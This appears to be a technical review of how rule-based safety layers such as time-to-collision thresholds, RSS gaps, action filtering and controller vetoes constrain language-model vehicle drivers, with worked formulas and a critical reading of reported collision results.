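# Rule-based safety layers on language-model drivers and how to measure their effect on collisions

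## How a language model drives, and where safety rules are added

A language-model driver uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to choose a vehicle's manoeuvre or path. The model receives a description of the traffic in words, images or both, and outputs an action such as slowing down or changing lanes. The car it controls is called the ego vehicle. Because the model sometimes chooses badly, many designers add a safety layer, a separate set of explicit rules or checks that can veto, constrain or correct its choice. Each testable condition in the layer, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead, is called a safety criterion.

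Language models are attractive as drivers because of their general knowledge. A person keeps back from a badly loaded truck without ever having seen a load fall, whereas a conventional learned system first needs many similar examples. In *LLM4AD*, a review of the field, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024) add that a language model can follow vague spoken requests and explain its decisions in plain words. They also warn that it can be slow and can state things that are false, which is why safety rules are added.

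### One decision, step by step

The truck example comes from *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023), an early design that later work still uses as a reference point. DiLu used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to drive a car on a simulated four-lane motorway. The model made one decision per second, and a run counted as a success if the car drove for 30 seconds at a reasonable speed without a collision.

For each decision, DiLu's software gives the language model a text description of the scene. The software reads the position, speed and acceleration of the ego vehicle and nearby vehicles directly from the simulator and inserts them into standard sentences, so the model doesn't have to recognise vehicles in camera images. The text also lists the available manoeuvres and states a driving intention, which by default is to drive safely and avoid collisions.

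The software then converts the description into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes, and uses it to search a memory of past situations for the closest matches. It copies those cases, along with the reasoning that worked in them, into the prompt, the text that the model receives. The memory starts with five cases that the researchers wrote by hand.

Next, the model reasons in writing and ends with a number that stands for one of five manoeuvres: accelerate, keep speed, decelerate, change lanes left or change lanes right. In one example that Wen and colleagues print in full, the car ahead was 44.63 m away and moving 1.15 m/s faster than the ego vehicle. The model concluded that it could accelerate.

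That number is still some way from a pedal or a steering wheel. According to Farama Foundation's *Control*, a page of the simulator's documentation, a "faster" command moves the car's target speed up a short list, by default 20, 25 and 30 m/s. A controller then sets the acceleration in proportion to the shortfall:

$$a = K(v_{\text{target}} - v)$$

Here $v$ is the current speed and $K$ is a fixed constant. A lane-change command similarly sets a new target lane, and a second controller turns the sideways distance to that lane into a steering angle. The language model picks the manoeuvre, and ordinary control code carries it out. One second later, the cycle repeats with the traffic in new positions.

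DiLu also learns between runs. After a crash, a stronger model, GPT-4, reads the decision that led to it, writes a corrected one and stores the correction in the memory. Without precedents from the memory, the median run ended in fewer than five steps.

The field has since moved on from this design. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the chipmaker NVIDIA, sorts 130 methods by the intermediate step between observation and action. In many of them, that step is now a predicted image, a map of occupied space or an internal state that nobody can read, rather than a paragraph of text. Many current systems, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and output a path instead of one of five commands. DiLu is still easier to learn from because every step can be inspected.

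### Why the choice can be wrong

Language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucination. In a car with cameras, the model may report an object that does not exist and brake unnecessarily, or it may miss a pedestrian; *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists both dangers. DiLu's scene descriptions came directly from the simulator, but the model could still reason incorrectly. In one printed case, it wrote that a gap of 29.55 m was larger than the preferred following distance of 30 m, though the error did no harm.

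Another one did. The ego vehicle was travelling at 19.34 m/s, and a car in the lane to its right was 0.34 m further along the road, at 17.82 m/s. GPT-3.5 found the distance appropriate and the other car slower, changed lanes and hit it. In its review, GPT-4 worked out the quantity that the first model had left out, the time to collision, which is the gap to another road user divided by the closing speed:

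$$\frac{0.34\ \text{m}}{19.34 - 17.82\ \text{m/s}} \approx 0.22\ \text{s}$$

Even this correction overstates the safety margin, because it doesn't subtract the length of a car. Two cars whose positions differ by 0.34 m are side by side, so subtracting a car's length would leave no gap at all. Still, a one-line check on time to collision would have blocked the lane change, and several of the safety layers in the literature contain such a check. The check can miss a small gap, though, because time to collision is undefined when the ego vehicle is not closing in on the other car.

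A second weakness is that the model has no built-in account of how a car moves. The instruction "change lanes to the right" doesn't specify how many metres the manoeuvre needs at a given speed. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, point out that when language models write out a path directly, they sometimes produce one that no real vehicle could follow. Tang and colleagues trace part of the problem to language, which describes distance and motion only indirectly. They note that "rubbish bin" and "stalled car" differ greatly in meaning, although a driver has to avoid both in the same way.

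Language models also respond slowly. Wen and colleagues report that each decision took 5 to 10 seconds in a system meant to decide every second. This was possible only because simulated traffic can be paused while the model computes. A real car at 25 m/s would travel 125 to 250 m in that time. Cui and colleagues measured delays of roughly 1.2 to 1.8 seconds in a real car connected to a model in the cloud.

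Replies have become much faster since 2023. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cut the delay of a 10-billion-parameter driving model from 717 to 151 milliseconds per frame on a single graphics processor. A car moving at 25 m/s travels 18 m during the longer delay and just under 4 m during the shorter one. *TacitVLA* (2026) describes a model that acts without waiting for its own written reasoning, which cuts delay by a factor of up to 3.4 with no loss of performance. Slowness is therefore a weaker objection than it was in 2023, although faster replies can still be wrong.

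### Four places where a rule can act

The earliest point at which safety rules can be added is before the model chooses an action, when software can remove options from the list. The simulator that DiLu used already does this in a small way. According to Farama Foundation's *Actions*, a lane change is unavailable at the edge of the road, and a model that picks it anyway keeps its speed and lane. Lin and colleagues filter the list using a map of the lanes, so on a road with no neighbouring lane their model can only follow the one it is in. Filtering takes little computation, but it only removes options that the software can rule out before the model has chosen.

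Rules can also go into the prompt. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) tested models whose instructions included avoiding any action that risks a collision and treating any time to collision below 2 seconds as dangerous. Nothing enforces these instructions if the model misreads them, gets the arithmetic wrong or does not comply, so this report does not count a rule that exists only in the prompt as a safety layer. Lin and colleagues put three German traffic rules in GPT-4o's prompt, on safe distance, needless braking and speed limits, and found that the model's first choice was safe slightly more often. They judged the gain too small to keep the rules in the prompt and moved them to a separate check.

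In such a check, the software examines the language model's proposed manoeuvre before the car carries it out, and can reject it. Designs differ in what happens after a rejection.

- The software can override the model, which means replacing its action with one that the safety layer picks. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *SARAD*, do this when a predicted collision risk passes a threshold; preset rules for emergency braking, lane keeping and minimum distance then take over.
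- It can move on to the model's next preference. Lin and colleagues ask for three ranked options and use the first that passes.
- It can ask again. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *GuardAD*, turn the violated rule into a sentence, add it to the prompt and let the model revise its answer.

If no proposal passes the safety layer's checks, the car needs a fail-safe action, usually braking in its lane. The intervention rate is the share of decision steps in which the layer changes what the vehicle does. It is useful to report this rate with any collision figure, because a layer that changes half of the model's decisions controls much of the driving.

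The last place is the controller. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, let GPT-4 name only a target lane. A model predictive controller, software that repeatedly computes the best steering and acceleration for the next few moments, then searches for a path to match. The path has to stay on the road and in the chosen lane, and it has to keep a distance of at least $L$ from the other cars there. Since nobody knows exactly where those cars will be, the controller works with a predicted range of positions for each and applies the limit to both ends of the range:

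$$|x - x_{\text{low}}| \geq L \quad \text{and} \quad |x - x_{\text{high}}| \geq L$$

where $x$ is the ego vehicle's own position along the road. If no path meets every condition, the lane choice has in effect failed a veto. The model hears about the failure and chooses again, and if that does not help, the car stays in its lane and brakes. One advantage of this arrangement is timing. The model decides once every five control steps, while the constraints apply at every step.

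Real systems combine these methods. Lin and colleagues filter the options, veto the ranked choices, and can pass the remaining safe region to a path planner as a constraint. They also tried putting rules in the prompt. When such a system has fewer collisions, it takes a carefully designed experiment to determine which part caused the reduction.

### Simulators, tests and measures

Most of those experiments take place in one of two simulators. DiLu uses highway-env, a lightweight open-source program that represents traffic mainly as positions, speeds and headings on a flat road. Users can set the number of lanes and the traffic density, and the Farama Foundation also lists scenarios such as a junction without signals, a motorway exit and overtaking against oncoming traffic. The systems of Wu, Lin and Wang and their colleagues all drove in highway-env too, so a good part of the evidence comes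 from a single program.

CARLA is an open-source simulator of city driving, with streets, buildings, adjustable weather and a choice of sensors (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, *CARLA*, 2017). A server computes the images and the physics, while a separate Python program controls the vehicles (*CARJAN*, 2025). CARLA also has its own safety module, which applies a published set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS (*A Survey on Simulators for Testing Self-Driving Cars*, 2021). Some tests in CARLA leave out vision. Cui and colleagues, for example, ran language models on its standard routes but wrote the scene descriptions from the simulator's internal data so that perception errors would not affect the scores.

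Both programs allow closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle's actions change what happens next. If the ego vehicle brakes late, the gap shrinks, and the model must make its next decision with less room. In an open-loop test, researchers score the model's outputs against recorded data without carrying them out. Open-loop tests are quick and use real traffic, but the recorded cars cannot react and no crash can occur. Lin and colleagues used 800 recorded urban scenes for their open-loop tests and highway-env for their closed-loop tests.

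A collision rate is the number of collisions divided by a stated exposure, such as runs, kilometres or hours. The choice of exposure strongly affects how safe the driving appears. If a car drives ten runs of 30 seconds at 25 m/s and crashes once, near the end of a run, its collision rate is 10% per run, about 0.13 per kilometre, or 12 per hour. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports a collision rate, the interval between collisions and collisions per kilometre, which makes its results easier to compare with others.

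Chance also affects the results when there are few runs. The starting traffic in a simulator is random, but it is set by a number called the seed, so researchers can repeat a run exactly by reusing its seed. Wen and colleagues ran each of their main settings with ten different seeds. Seeds also make a fair ablation possible, in which researchers remove one component and keep everything else the same. To test a safety layer, they would run the same model and prompt on the same seeds with the layer on and with it off.

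### Four views of the safety layer

Researchers disagree about how such a layer should work, and they fall into four groups. Some set fixed limits, such as a minimum distance or a maximum risk score, and overrule the model whenever its choice would break one. Others want software to check each proposed manoeuvre, before the car acts, against every movement the surrounding traffic could make within stated assumptions. A third group tells the model which rule it broke so that it can correct its reasoning and choose again. The fourth would let the language model only adjust settings, such as the target speed, for a conventional system that drives the car.

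## Fixed limits that overrule the model

The simplest of the four views is that a few readable limits should overrule the language model. The designers decide in advance which situations are unacceptable, such as following the car ahead too closely, and write code that intervenes before the car gets into one. Nobody then has to work out why the model chose badly.

The main argument for fixed limits is practical. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, point out that it is very hard to write a formula for good driving that balances comfort, safety and progress as a person would. Writing down a few things that a car must not do takes far less work. An engineer can read such a limit and test it without the model, and it stays in force when the developers replace the model.

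### From measurement to fallback

In a threshold check, the software measures the gap between the ego vehicle and the nearest other vehicle, and the speed of each. It then uses these measurements to calculate one quantity, such as the time to collision, and compares that with a fixed number. The model's action goes ahead if the result is acceptable; otherwise, the software replaces the action with a fallback, usually braking.

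*InterFuserDVS* (2026) describes a check of this kind in CARLA, applied to a neural network rather than a language model. The software compares the car's planned path with a map of predicted obstacles at six moments, from the present to 2 seconds ahead, and calculates the free distance, allowing a margin of typically 2.5 m. If the free distance is less than 3 m or the distance the car covers in one second at its current speed, whichever is larger, the software overrides the controller and applies the emergency brake. At 10 m/s, the limit is 10 m.

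In the simulated traffic of *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026), where language models control the cars, the brakes come on if the time to collision is below 2 seconds, or if the gap is below 3 m and closing faster than 2 m/s. Both tests need only a subtraction or a division, so they can run many times between the model's decisions. In *RT-Safe* (2026), where general-purpose models steer through a simulated environment that keeps moving while they compute, the average decision took 18.9 seconds.

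*Sustained Heterogeneity* also includes a small ablation of its safety layer. The full layer has a last-resort rule that limits a car to 0.5 m/s once the gap falls below 0.2 m. With the full layer, 22 cars on about 230 m of road had no collisions. With a softer version they had 84, and with a minimal version 7,848. These figures come from a single seed, and a total of 7,848 among 22 cars almost certainly counts the same contacts many times. The last-resort rule also prevents contact almost by construction, because it nearly stops a car 20 cm from the next one. The ablation is still direct evidence that language models in dense traffic can depend heavily on the code around them.

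### How large a gap is enough

The best-known method for setting a minimum gap is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the set of rules that CARLA's safety module applies. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas, starting with the rule that a driver should not hit someone from behind. It does not depend on how a car chooses its actions, so designers can place it over a language model.

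The rear car has to leave enough room to stop even if the car in front brakes hard without warning. The smallest safe gap between the two bumpers is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; \rho v_r + \frac{a_r\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a_r\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

where

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- $\rho$ is the response time, before the rear car starts to brake;
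- $a_r$ is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- $b_r$ is the least braking that the rear car will apply afterwards;
- $b_f$ is the hardest braking that the rear car allows for in the front car.

After the zero, the first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, since that car also moves forward while it stops. If the sum is negative, the required gap is zero.

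Suppose that the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s behind a car at 20 m/s. Its response time is 0.5 seconds, during which it might accelerate at up to 3 m/s². It can then count on braking at 4 m/s², while the car in front might brake at 8 m/s². The required gap is

$$25(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(3)(0.5)^2 + \frac{26.5^2}{2(4)} - \frac{20^2}{2(8)} \approx 12.5 + 0.4 + 87.8 - 25.0 \approx 76\ \text{m}$$

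Now suppose the actual gap is 40 m and the ego vehicle is closing at 5 m/s, so the time to collision is 8 seconds. A 2-second limit would not overrule the model until the gap had shrunk to 10 m, but under RSS the car is already 36 m too close.

The two checks disagree because time to collision assumes that both cars keep their present speeds, while RSS allows for the front car braking. If the front car braked at 8 m/s², it would stop after 25 m, leaving the ego vehicle 65 m to stop. In the RSS worst case, the ego vehicle needs about 101 m, so it would hit the stationary car at roughly 17 m/s. When both cars travel at 25 m/s, time to collision is undefined however small the gap, while RSS requires a gap of about 62 m.

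When the gap becomes too small, RSS allows the car to keep accelerating, within the stated maximum, during the response time. After that, the car must brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than $b_f$. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds formal proofs for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation counts as dangerous only when the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too short, so a car alongside in the next lane does not trigger the rule.

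Unlike most safety rules, this one comes with a proof, but it depends on numbers that somebody has to choose. If the ego vehicle could count on braking at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap in the example would fall from 76 m to 32 m, and the 40 m gap would be safe. If instead the front car could stop instantly, the required gap would rise to 101 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that cautious values cover more cases but produce a car that holds up traffic, and they want regulators to set the values. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative, which is desirable when a car has to come with a safety guarantee.

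### SurrealDriver: fixed distances and a coach

*SurrealDriver* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses much simpler safety criteria. GPT-4 drove a car through a town in CARLA under two levels of rules. The mandatory rules were to stop at red lights and to stop, at any speed, if a vehicle or pedestrian was less than 10 m away. The advisory rules included slowing down within 20 m of a vehicle or pedestrian, slowing before junctions and staying at least 1 m from moving cars.

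GPT-4 received these criteria as ordinary sentences, and Jin and colleagues describe no code that enforced them, so the criteria were "mandatory" only in wording. SurrealDriver therefore tests whether sensible limits help a model that is free to ignore them, and its results are weaker evidence for overruling the model than they appear.

The system also had a short-term memory, which added the model's last few decisions to the prompt, and a coach, a second language-model agent that evaluated the model's recent driving and wrote guidelines for it. To prepare the coach, the researchers had 10 expert and 14 novice drivers complete a 5.7 km urban route, then interviewed each for up to two hours. They used the experts' accounts in the coach's prompt as examples of good driving and the novices' as examples of bad driving.

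Jin and colleagues added the three parts one at a time, so their results show how much each addition contributed. With all three in place, collisions per metre fell by 81%.

| Configuration | Collisions per km | Fall from previous row | Share of total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No criteria, memory or coach | 14.5 | – | – |
| Safety criteria added | 9.2 | 36% | 45% |
| Short-term memory added | 5.0 | 45% | 36% |
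| Coach added | 2.8 | 45% | 19% |

The criteria account for a little under half of the total fall in collisions, and the coach for about a fifth. These shares depend partly on the order in which the parts were added, because the coach came last, when fewer collisions remained to prevent. Compared with the previous row, the criteria reduced collisions by the smallest percentage of the three.

Jin and colleagues write in their published summary that the safety criteria cut collisions by 57.46%, but the rates they report give reductions of 36% by distance and 43% by time. *SurrealDriver* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the later version of the paper, reports the same results, but its summary credits the whole 81% reduction to the expert drivers' demonstrations, which reached the language-model driver through the coach.

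Neither version gives the number of collisions, but the other figures allow a good guess. Multiplying each configuration's running time by its collisions per second gives 292.5, 325, 227.5 and 325. All four are exact multiples of 32.5, as expected if simulated time ran 32.5 times slower than real time. The researchers did slow the simulation to give GPT-4 time to answer. If so, there were 9, 10, 7 and 10 collisions, and the car without any safety criteria covered only about 620 m. If the criteria had no effect, a difference as large as the one between the first two rows would occur by chance about one time in five. The full 81% difference is much harder to explain by chance.

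The car also drove slowly. Dividing collisions per second by collisions per metre gives an average speed of 2.8 m/s at the start and under 2 m/s for the full system. According to the later version, the researchers had made other vehicles and pedestrians more prone to sudden moves, such as running red lights, which helps explain why a slow car crashed so often.

Two of the printed examples show what enforcement would have changed. Without the criteria, the model changed lanes when it was 5 m behind another car and hit it. In a later example, with a guideline from the coach, the model also changed lanes about 5 m behind a slower car, but didn't collide. Jin and colleagues present this move as a sign of improved skill, although the mandatory rule required the car to stop. The coach had earlier marked the driver down for stopping too often, which encouraged behavior the rule prohibited.

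### Removing bad options before the choice

A rule in code is harder for the model to break. *Hybrid-Driving* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses hand-written rules to remove unreasonable manoeuvres from the list before passing it to GPT-3.5. The rules use the positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles, so they can block a lane change into an occupied space as well as one off the edge of the road.

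What remains on the list goes to the model with a risk score for each manoeuvre. The scores come from a knowledge graph, a network of linked records, in this case of traffic situations. To build it, the researchers let a car drive at random in highway-env and recorded about 100,000 frames for each traffic setting. The software divides the space around the ego vehicle into four areas and grades each by time to collision, from 0 for 4 seconds or more to 4 for less than one second, with −1 for an empty area. A weighted sum of the grades is the risk of the situation. The risk of a manoeuvre $a$ is then the average risk of the situations that followed it in the recordings:

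$$\text{risk}_a = \frac{\sum_j f_j r_j}{\sum_j f_j}$$

Here $r_j$ is the risk of situation $j$ and $f_j$ is the number of times the manoeuvre led to it. If a lane change led three times to a situation with a risk of 2 and once to a situation with a risk of 0.4, its score would be 1.6. The model can disregard these scores but not the filter.

Wang and colleagues tested the two parts separately, so their experiment shows unusually clearly what the rules contributed. They ran each configuration for 40 rounds of 30 decisions in each setting. The figures below show the rounds without a collision.

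| Configuration | 4 lanes, light traffic | 5 lanes, denser | 5 lanes, densest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 3 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Model and graph | 7 of 40 | 9 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Model and rules | 20 of 40 | 12 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Model, graph and rules | 32 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

In light traffic, the rules alone prevented collisions in 17 rounds. In the densest traffic they did so in 3, no more than the graph did, and 34 of the 40 rounds still ended in a collision. Wang and colleagues explain that the rules prevent common collisions, while the graph helps in situations the rules do not cover. This fits the results, since dense traffic produces more combinations of vehicles than anyone is likely to write rules for. Because the rules only remove options, they also cannot help when all the model's remaining options are bad.

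### A learned risk score as the trigger

Wu and colleagues try to avoid writing so many rules by hand. In their system, SARAD, a small language model estimates the danger, and fixed rules act on the estimate. The model has only 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so it runs quickly. It receives the traffic situation and the proposed manoeuvre and predicts, as a score between 0 and 1, whether a collision will follow within 2 seconds. If the score exceeds a set threshold, preset rules for braking, lane-keeping or distance take over, depending on the level of risk.

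Wu and colleagues made the predictor by fine-tuning an existing model, or training it further, on 40,000 examples from the simulator. Half came from the three frames before a collision, and half from moments with no collision risk. The trained predictor can weigh gaps, speeds and lanes together without a hand-written formula. This makes the rule less transparent, though, because nobody can read why one lane change scored 0.3 and another 0.7, even though the threshold itself is readable. The training examples also leave out borderline cases, such as near misses, where an accurate score matters most.

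SARAD's results provide little evidence about collisions. The larger language model in the system mainly helps train a small neural network. Early in training, it suggests manoeuvres in place of the random ones the network would otherwise try, and it does this less as training goes on. The reported measures are episode length and a reward that combines speed with a penalty for crashing. Each episode ended at a collision or after 40 seconds. Over the last 80,000 steps of training, the average episode lasted 23.3 seconds for an ordinary network and 24.9 seconds for the full system, a gain of 7%. The total reward was 22.6 for the ordinary network and 24.2 for the full system.

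The episode lengths set a lower bound on the collision rate, which neither measure gives directly. If every episode without a collision lasted the full 40 seconds, an average of 24.9 seconds means that at least 37% of episodes ended in a crash. For the ordinary network, the minimum is 41%. The network was still exploring during these training episodes, so they do not describe the finished driver. The comparison also does not isolate the predictor's effect, because every version of SARAD had one. Replacing a conventional statistical predictor with the language model, while keeping the rest the same, lengthened the average episode by half a second.

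### The same idea over a neural planner

The most complete test of limits with the power to overrule came before language-model drivers. SafetyNet, from Toyota's Woven Planet, placed a rule layer over a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating 300 hours of human driving. The network proposed a path, and the layer tested it in three ways:

- whether the car could physically follow it, using limits on acceleration, curvature and how abruptly either changes;
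- whether it was legal, which excluded running a red light or stop sign, ignoring another vehicle's right of way and leaving the road;
- whether it might cause a collision, judged by overlap with the predicted positions of other road users and by limits on distance, time to collision and headway, the time the car would take to cover the gap at its own speed.

If the path failed any test, the software generated alternatives that kept a steady speed, kept a distance or made an emergency stop. It tested those too, and chose the acceptable one closest to the network's original path. This is gentler than braking every time, because the car can often continue with a small correction.

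Vitelli and colleagues replayed 80 hours of recorded city driving in a closed-loop simulator, where other road users could slow down to avoid the ego vehicle but otherwise kept to their recorded paths. Turning the layer on cut the network's collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles, a fall of 95%. Close calls fell by 40%, and uncomfortable braking by 92%. The layer also made the car more hesitant. It fell well behind the recorded human driver 29.5% more often, which the researchers accept in exchange for fewer collisions.

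Networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving had many more collisions on their own, but with the layer on, their collision rate was also close to zero. Safety therefore depended much more on the limits than on how well the network drove. Vitelli and colleagues then drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with human safety drivers on board, and the fallback was in control for 7.9% of the driving time.

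A similar layer could in principle check a language model's driving, since the tests apply to a path regardless of what produced it. But the model would have to output a path, or other software would have to convert a command such as "change lanes left" into one first. SafetyNet's layer also relied on a detailed map and a separate program that predicted other vehicles' movements, and most language-model drivers in highway-env have neither.

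### Where fixed limits fall short

It is often hard to say why a limit has the value it has. Three papers use 2 seconds, for example, but in different ways. *Sustained Heterogeneity* triggers the brakes when the time to collision falls below 2 seconds, while *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* gives the same figure to the model only as advice. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) treats an object ahead as high-risk if the ego vehicle, at its present speed, could reach it within 2 seconds. If that calculation ignores the other car's movement, as the wording suggests, the limit is much stricter. In the earlier example, with the ego vehicle at 25 m/s and the car in front at 20 m/s, four plausible limits give very different results.

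| Limit | Smallest acceptable gap | Is 40 m acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance of 10 m | 10 m | Yes |
| Time to collision of 2 s | 10 m | Yes |
| 2 s at the ego vehicle's own speed | 50 m | No |
| RSS, with the values used above | 76 m | No |

The fixed 10 m limit comes from SurrealDriver, which drove in a town, so a motorway is not a fair test of it. But the limit also works poorly at town speeds. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 12 m to stop, before adding any response time, so a rule that acts at 10 m acts too late for a stationary obstacle. In a slow queue, the same rule stops the car much too early. The drivers whom Jin and colleagues interviewed knew that the right gap depends on speed. One expert described keeping about 10 m at a speed limit of 40 and about 20 m at 60. The advisory rule to slow down at 20 m helps, but it doesn't change with speed either.

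Rules can also conflict. *InterFuserDVS* has a rule that stops the car when the network's predicted probability of a red light is above 0.7. Since the network sometimes detects a red light that isn't there, a second rule sends the car across the junction after 50 seconds of waiting. The second rule also sends the car through a real red light if the car has waited there for 50 seconds.

Janssen and colleagues rank their rules to resolve conflicts between them. Their system, which also sits over a neural network, normally gives way to an emergency vehicle approaching a junction. If the ego vehicle is already inside the junction, a higher-ranked rule gives it right of way so that it clears the space instead of stopping in the emergency vehicle's path. In simulated encounters with vehicles running a red light, the complete system had 89% fewer collisions than the network alone. People set both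 the ranking and the risk values by hand and have to get them right. In the paper's settings, a high-risk pedestrian has a strength of 7 and a high-risk car a strength of 4.

RSS avoids some of these conflicts by design. The software calculates a maximum acceleration for each surrounding vehicle and applies the lowest of these limits, which satisfies all the others. This works because the rules never require a car to speed up to escape one behind it. If they did, a car with one vehicle close in front and another close behind could be required to brake and accelerate at the same time.

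The hardest problem is that fixed limits are checked against the present situation or one simple prediction of it, while traffic can develop in many ways. In SafetyNet's failure case, the network had steered close to the line in the middle of the road, which no limit prohibited, and every check passed. An oncoming car then suddenly changed speed, and none of the fallback paths left a comfortable distance between the two vehicles. Vitelli and colleagues attribute the failure to the missing limit on distance from the line and to a check that did not fully allow for uncertainty about what other drivers would do. Another rule would fix the first cause, but the second calls for a different kind of check, such as Lin and colleagues' calculation of every position that the surrounding vehicles could reach.

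## Checking every possible movement of other traffic before acting

Supporters of the second view argue that, before the car acts, software must calculate whether the language model's choice could still end safely, given how the car can physically move and everything other drivers are permitted to do. They argue that neither the model's explanation nor a single measurement can justify trusting that choice.

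This kind of check comes from robotics. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes software that looks ahead over a fixed period and intervenes if an action could lead to a state where a violation becomes possible, even if the next move looks acceptable on its own. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), training can encourage a driving model to follow its stated reasoning, but guaranteed constraints still come mainly from rule-based software outside the model.

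### A path search that can veto the model

In the 2023 design by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 names a target lane and a model predictive controller searches for a path in it. The model receives a description of a three-lane road, including which cars are faster or slower, the estimated times to collision and a guess at what each driver intends. The controller then looks for the accelerations and steering angles that minimise

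$$-x_{t+k} + \sum_{i=t}^{t+k-1} \lVert u_{i+1} - u_i \rVert$$

where $x_{t+k}$ is the car's position along the road at the end of the planning period and $u_i$ is the acceleration and steering at step $i$. In other words, the car should get as far as possible with few abrupt changes, while staying on the road and keeping its distance.

GPT-4 chooses the lane, which simplifies the controller's search. If the controller had to choose the lane too, the problem would be much harder to solve, and Wang and colleagues found that it often had no solution. If the search fails, the controller rejects the lane and GPT-4 has to choose again. A failed search can also end a lane change that has already begun.

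When no lane works, the car stays where it is and brakes at

$$\frac{v_e^2 - v_f^2}{2(g - \epsilon)}$$

where $v_e$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the car in front, $g$ is the smallest gap that the prediction allows and $\epsilon$ is a safety margin. At 30 m/s behind a car at 20 m/s, with 50 m left after the margin, the result is 5 m/s². With 20 m left it is 12.5 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. The formula also ignores the car behind. Wang and colleagues accept this because their ego vehicle usually drives faster than the rest of the traffic.

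Wang and colleagues first tested the system in five runs of 300 control steps each. GPT-4 made more than 300 decisions across these runs, and the system had no collisions. DriveLikeAHuman, an earlier language-model driver, crashed in four of its five runs, after roughly 30 to 50 steps, and the other run had an error in a call to the language model. Wang and colleagues blame the crashes on DriveLikeAHuman's simple controller and on a rule of thumb that ignores how a car moves. But the two systems differ in much more than the veto, so the comparison doesn't isolate the veto's effect. Five runs without a collision are also compatible with a true crash rate as high as 45% per run.

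A second experiment is more informative because it includes an ablation. The car had to move into an occupied lane in stages. It first stayed in its lane, then moved towards the line to see whether the driver behind would make room, and finally completed the change. GPT-4 used recent time-to-collision values to judge whether that driver was cooperative or aggressive. A separate "reflection" module corrected GPT-4 if it skipped a stage or broke a minimum safety requirement.

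| System | Collisions | Completed lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| DriveLikeAHuman | 47.1% | 41.2% |
| Full system | 0% | 100% |
| Without the fail-safe action | 23.1% | 76.9% |
| Without the reflection module | 0% | 92.3% |

Wang and colleagues report 17 runs, which fits the row for DriveLikeAHuman (8 collisions and 7 completed changes), but the two ablation rows fit 13. The version without the fail-safe action had three collisions. That is a small number, but the result makes sense because the car still needs a safe action to take after a veto.

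The veto has gaps. Wang and colleagues' published conditions apply the minimum distance only to cars in the chosen lane, although a car changing lanes spends part of the manoeuvre in its old lane. The controller also tests only the two ends of each predicted range. If another car could be anywhere from 0 to 30 m ahead and the minimum distance is 10 m, a planned position 15 m ahead would pass both tests because it is 15 m from each end, even though the other car could be exactly there.

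The method also assumes that each predicted range contains the other car's true position. Researchers can ensure this in a simulator, but on real roads someone would have to show that the ranges are wide enough.

### Turning words into something software can check

SANDRA, from the Technical University of Munich, deals with this assumption more thoroughly. As described earlier, the language model ranks three options and the car uses the first that passes. Each option pairs one of four speed actions with one of three lane actions, such as "accelerate, right lane", so the model can choose from up to 12 pairs.

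A word like "accelerate" is too vague for a proof because it doesn't specify how hard or for how long. Lin and colleagues therefore translate each action into linear temporal logic, a notation for what must be true over time. They use $\mathbf{G}$ for "at every step of the planning period" and $\mathbf{F}$ for "at some step". Together, $\mathbf{FG}$ means "from some step until the end".

| Action | Formula | Meaning |
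|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | $\mathbf{G}(\lvert a \rvert \leq 0.2)$ | Acceleration stays within 0.2 m/s² of zero |
| Accelerate | $\mathbf{G}(a > 0.2)$ | The car gains speed throughout |
| Decelerate | $\mathbf{G}(a < -0.2)$ | The car loses speed throughout |
| Stop | $\mathbf{FG}(\text{standstill})$ | The car comes to rest and stays there |
| Follow lane | $\mathbf{G}(\text{in current lane})$ | The car never leaves its lane |
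| Change lane | $\mathbf{FG}(\text{in next lane})$ | The car reaches the next lane and stays in it |

The software joins the two halves of a pair with "and", so "accelerate, follow lane" becomes $\mathbf{G}(a > 0.2) \land \mathbf{G}(\text{in current lane})$, which is either true or false for any given path.

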